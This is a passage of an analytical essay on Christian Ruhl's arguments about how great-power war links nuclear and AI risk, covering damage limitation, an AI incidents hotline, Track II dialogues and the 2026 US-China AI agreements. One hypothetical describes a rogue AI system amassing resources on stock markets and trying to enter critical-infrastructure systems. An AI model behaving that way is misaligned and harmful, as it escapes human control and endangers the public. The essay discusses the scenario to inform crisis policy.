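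Ruhl notes that some scholars expect a third nuclear power to make everyone more cautious, and he does not claim that three powers must be less stable than two. If states are less inclined to automate dangerously when they are confident they could retaliate, having more warheads that could survive an attack might give China less reason to take risks with AI. The United States, however, might have more reason to take such risks because it would face two rivals.

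### How a war could worsen other risks

War can also increase the danger from AI, as Ruhl suggested with his *AMA* questions about Russian bioweapons, computing power and postwar values.

Ruhl makes his fullest argument on the biological question. In his July 2023 nuclear guide, while discussing disarmament, he suggested that states that give up nuclear weapons might look for a "substitute deterrent" in biological weapons. This could be worse for the world, because a stolen warhead can destroy one city, while a stolen sample of an engineered virus could infect everyone.

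His evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States, Britain and France lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear forces grew. According to the scholar Susan Martin, the Americans and British lost interest partly because they thought it unwise to develop a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons that others could copy. So the two kinds of weapon seem to serve a similar purpose. Ruhl warns against making too much of this. If governments had seen the weapons as equals, some would have chosen biological ones, but none of these three did. The three were also allies, so their choices weren't independent.

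This is weak evidence for a claim about Russia. The three countries all moved from biological weapons to nuclear ones, and Ruhl gives no example of a state that ran short of nuclear weapons and turned to biological ones. Disarmament is also a poor guide to what a government would do during a war. Three months later Ruhl published a guide for donors on catastrophic biological risks, but the historical evidence for substitution is the Cold War record he had already described.

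Ruhl is also sceptical of some scholars' fear that a single use of nuclear weapons would break the "nuclear taboo" and make all weapons of mass destruction more acceptable. Limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities did collapse in the Second World War, but Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s didn't lead other states to use them. The United States and its allies punished Syria with air strikes in 2017 and 2018, and Ruhl thinks the response to a violation may matter more than the violation itself. A desperate Russia might still turn to biological weapons, whether or not the taboo had been broken.

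Ruhl raises the question of computing power but says little more about it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could halt much of AI development. That might give safety researchers more time. But the war might also destroy the few points in the supply chain through which governments can control who builds powerful systems, and leave the survivors racing to rebuild. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

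Ruhl's concern about values draws heavily on a 2023 book chapter by Belfield about how civilisations might recover from collapse. Belfield argues that today's relative peace and liberalism may be better than average, so a civilisation that had to start again would probably end up with something worse. Recovery might also favour militarised, totalitarian states. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so these claims can't be checked against a real case.

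Ruhl finds a more concrete version in American plans for keeping a government running after a nuclear attack. As he understands them, President Eisenhower's plans would have let a handful of his friends take power, nationalise industries and restructure the government. Ruhl proposes that donors fund a study group to press for plans that include a way back to constitutional democracy. The idea has a precedent in the commission on continuity of government that two think tanks, one on the left and one on the right, set up in 2002.

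### Limiting the damage

If accidents can start a nuclear war, prevention will not always work. Ruhl therefore wants more effort on what he calls the "right of boom", measures that limit the damage after someone has used a nuclear weapon. He compares this to road safety, where traffic lights and driving licences prevent crashes, but people also want seatbelts, airbags and ambulances. The nuclear equivalents include shelters, food stocks, ways to stop a limited war from growing, and war plans that avoid setting cities on fire.

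The death toll of a nuclear war depends heavily on the war's size. Ruhl cites a 2022 estimate that a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs would kill 27 million people directly and more than 250 million through starvation, as soot blocks sunlight and crops fail. A hundred times the Hiroshima death toll of 70,000 to 140,000 would be only 7 to 14 million. Critics think the climate models behind such estimates exaggerate. Ruhl replies that even if the true number were half as large, more than 100 million people would starve. Preventing a small nuclear war from growing could therefore save more lives than almost anything else a donor might fund.

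Few donors fund it. Ruhl searched a database of about ten years of grants, counted everything that could plausibly qualify, and estimated that it received 3.3% of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues. Most of the experts he consulted thought even this was too high, including James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who called it an upper bound. Acton had an interest in the answer, since Founders Pledge has given $2.4 million over three years to "Averting Armageddon", a Carnegie project that he leads with Ankit Panda. They are studying which limits on a nuclear war might hold and the technical obstacles to maintaining them.

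Philanthropists had been spending about $47 million a year on nuclear security before the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, withdrew. One-thirtieth of that, about $1.6 million, went to damage limitation, and the Carnegie grant provides half that amount, $800,000 a year. A reader of the *AMA* asked Ruhl to imagine a very good outcome, and he hoped that damage limitation's share of the funding would reach a quarter within three years.

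The main objection to limiting the damage of a war is that it makes war more likely, because leaders who think their country could survive may be more willing to fight. The expected harm is the probability of war multiplied by the damage. A measure that cuts the damage by a fifth therefore does net harm only if it makes war more than 25% more likely (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), though nobody can measure either number well.

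Ruhl replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that fear of a crash doesn't prevent drunk driving or brake failure, and that nuclear history includes drunk leaders and faulty equipment. He also doubts that leaders weigh death tolls so carefully. He thinks they are horrified by mass death but don't distinguish between 100 million and 200 million deaths, and then think about the next election. He offered to bet that an experimental war game would confirm this. As far as he can tell, war planners ignore nuclear winter, and most of its victims would be poor people in other countries, whose deaths from hunger already have little influence on rich governments.

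The reply is most convincing for measures that protect those people, such as emergency food supplies or changes to target lists. It is less convincing for shelters and missile defences, which protect a leader's own voters and which a rival might mistake for preparations to attack. Ruhl also suggested that threats may be more credible when carrying them out would not destroy one's own society, which could strengthen deterrence. But such threats are more credible because the leader is more willing to carry them out, and the critics fear that willingness.

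## Hotlines and unofficial talks as a way to lower several risks at once

Better communication between Washington and Beijing might reduce the danger from both AI and nuclear weapons, whereas shelters and food stocks offer no protection against a dangerous AI system. Ruhl has backed two cheap ways to improve communication: hotlines for use in a crisis, and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival states.

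### An AI incidents hotline

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. A few weeks later, in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed that the two governments set up a hotline for incidents involving civilian or military AI, or at least explicitly agree to discuss such incidents on existing lines. Such an agreement would avoid harder subjects, such as American export controls on chips.

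Ruhl took his models from the Cold War. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office without stopping to chat with a girl. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which their leaders later used during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A second agreement, in 1971, covered accidents with nuclear weapons and advance warning of planned missile launches.

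Ruhl gives two examples of calls that might be made on an AI hotline. In one, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. In the other, China learns that a leading AI laboratory in a third country has trained a very capable system that is behaving strangely. The system is amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to prevent a catastrophe.

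The call about the stray machine works if China believes it, but the call about the rogue system also requires a plan. Even if two governments agree there is an emergency, they still have to decide how to shut down computers in another country.

Ruhl also suggested that each side could notify the other of major training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and of new military systems that use AI. He pointed out that an executive order by President Biden already required American companies to make similar reports to their own government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this part of the proposal no longer has an American precedent.

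If governments told each other about their training runs, each would have some evidence of how fast the other was moving, which could help with the imagined races that Ruhl and Belfield warned about. But a government could leave out the runs it most wanted to hide, and honestly reporting a very large run might alarm its rival into starting a larger one.

### Would China answer?

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The two countries had set up a hotline three years earlier, but American officials struggled to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. The two countries added a military line in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed North America, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. His ministry said that the United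 States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The main objection to Ruhl's proposal is that a better hotline won't help if Chinese leaders stay silent on purpose, to show anger or to keep the Americans guessing. They may also suspect that a reliable line would make American forces bolder near China's coast, much as critics of damage limitation fear that shelters would make leaders bolder.

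Ruhl raises the balloon case and accepts that China has a history of ignoring such calls. He replies that this may be an even stronger reason to work on hotlines, because the two countries need to build the shared habit of crisis communication that the Americans and Soviets developed after the Cuban missile crisis. But that habit came from a fright both sides shared, and Ruhl also argues that it would be too dangerous to wait for an AI version of that crisis, so the United States and China have to develop the habit some other way.

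Routine use of the line might help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Officials who exchange notices every month at least know who is at the other end of the line, and that may be a better reason to include training runs in the notices than the information itself. China would also have its own reasons to use the line, as in Ruhl's example of the rogue system, where China makes the call.

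There is some evidence that existing hotlines have helped. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise US attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US officer, reportedly used the military line to tell his counterpart that he would call before any attack. But that call came before any incident, whereas the failures in 2001 and 2023 came after a collision and a shootdown. Ruhl acknowledges that hotlines are hard to assess because most of the conversations are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without them.

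In a separate article that month, he described faults that would remain even if China always answered. The existing systems connect too slowly and were not built to survive an attack or the wider effects of a major war. He wants a faster dedicated channel that both countries would protect against damage.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Two years after Ruhl's article, the United States and China agreed to create a channel that resembles the one he proposed. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries' delegations at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 discussed how to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. In its account of the summit, China also called for better use of existing communication channels, including military ones, according to CSIS's *Unpacking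 President Trump’s Visit to China*.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific proposal, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). He made the offer to Chinese officials in New York and did not include chip export controls in it, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the same round of trade talks had included a first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first only under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

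Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. They would also "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, a phrase that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both sides. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but its one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

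The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline, but the public record up to 24 November 2026 shows no sign of a working one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month.

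The agreement also fits Ruhl's examples imperfectly. Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but the rogue system in Ruhl's example belongs to a third country. The stray machine in the South China Sea would presumably fall under the military memorandum. Neither government's announcement mentions giving notice of training runs.

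Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain always under human control but does not mention a military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Even Bessent's version would do little about hyperwar, because people already decide whether to start major operations, and Ruhl worries about the thousands of smaller decisions that machines might make once the fighting has begun.

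### Paying for unofficial talks

Governments have to build hotlines, but donors can pay for the meetings at which experts work out what a hotline should do. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has supported such meetings and the CNAS workshop on military AI, acting on the idea that better relations between great powers lower several risks together.

The people at a Track II dialogue are typically academics, retired officers and former officials. They can try out ideas that their governments haven't approved and then report back to people in office. They can also keep meeting when official contact stops, as it did in July 2024, when China suspended arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

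In 2023 Ruhl knew of only one Track II dialogue between the United States and China on strategic nuclear issues. He estimated that adding another would cost about $250,000 a year. After the MacArthur Foundation left the field, philanthropists were spending about $32 million a year on nuclear security, so less than 1% of that money could double the number of dialogues. A second dialogue probably wouldn't double the benefit, because the two countries have a limited supply of suitable experts and many of the same people might attend both.

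American and Chinese experts held informal nuclear talks in 2024 that news reports called the first in five years. This suggests there was even less contact in 2023 than Ruhl's count implied.

Founders Pledge has since reported funding dialogues between American and Chinese experts, and has suggested that these talks helped bring about a statement by Biden and Xi. When the two presidents met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

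The timing is consistent with this, but other events also preceded the statement. The United States had committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Since the United States had already committed, only China's agreement needs explaining, and official diplomacy could explain it without any help from donors. Better evidence would be testimony from a Chinese participant who had briefed the government, or wording in the leaders' statement that came from a dialogue's papers. Founders Pledge also has an interest in a generous reading, because it raises money partly on its results.

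The same caution applies to Ruhl's article and the 2026 agreement, because others had the idea too. Ruhl himself writes that a US national commission on AI had already proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing rivalry.

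Even if the dialogues did bring about the Lima statement, how much it reduced the danger depends on whether either country was likely to let a machine make the launch decision. The study of Chinese military procurement that AI Frontiers cited found no requests about nuclear decisions, so the statement may have confirmed what both sides already intended. It could still be useful as a first agreement that later ones could build on.

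### How much would each risk fall?

Ruhl's approach is attractive because one measure might lower several risks. Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose the chance of a great-power war over some period is 20%, and better communication cuts it to 15%. Suppose also that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 10% with a war and 0.5% without, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 6% with a war and 4% without.

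The total nuclear risk starts at 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 2.4%. After the improvement it is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 0.5% = 1.925%, a fall of 0.475 percentage points. The same calculation for AI gives a fall of only 0.1 points.

| Invented example | Before | After | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 2.4% | 1.925% | 0.475 |
| AI catastrophe | 4.4% | 4.3% | 0.1 |
| AI catastrophe, if the risk without war also falls from 4% to 3.5% | 4.4% | 3.875% | 0.525 |

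Each risk falls by the drop in the chance of war multiplied by the extra danger war brings. In this example, war makes a nuclear catastrophe twenty times as likely but an AI catastrophe only one and a half times as likely, because most of the danger from AI also exists in peacetime. Lowering the chance of war therefore cuts nuclear risk by about a fifth and AI risk by about 2%.

The last row of the table adds an effect on competition short of war. If the same measure also makes governments and companies less inclined to rush, and this lowers the peacetime risk from AI by half a point, the total reduction in AI risk is slightly larger than the reduction in nuclear risk. But a hotline could also make leaders feel safer and race harder, and a rise of about 0.12 points in the peacetime risk would cancel the whole benefit for AI.

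A hotline would thus lower AI risk by much only if it changed the race as well as the odds of a war. So far there is little sign of a change in the race. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the pledge on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could strain relations.

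The planned dialogue is much more ambitious than the hotline and might do more. Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the two countries agreed on tests and believed each other's results, each would have less reason to fear losing the race by being cautious.

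### Can donors make a difference?

The example assumes that something cuts the chance of war by five percentage points, which is an enormous effect for a hotline, let alone a few meetings. Ruhl and Clare called tractability their biggest concern about work on great-power competition. The agreements of 2026 only partly ease that concern. They show that the two governments can cooperate on AI while competing, but they came out of meetings between two presidents, and a quarrel over Taiwan could end them, as one ended the arms control talks in 2024.

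A donor could reply that the talks are cheap enough to be worth funding even if they achieve very little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $250,000 dialogue lowers the chance of war by a hundredth of a percentage point. On the figures above, nuclear risk then falls by about one in 105,000. If a nuclear catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the dialogue saves about 950 lives on average, at roughly $260 each. But nobody could detect such a small effect. The money is wasted if the true effect is zero, and the talks do harm if they give either side false confidence.

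Ruhl does not conclude that donors should put this work first. He has said he would not rank nuclear security funding above biosecurity and transformative technology. One possible reason, based on the invented figures, is that even if donors could abolish great-power war, the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall only from 4.4% to 4%, unless the peace also slowed the race.
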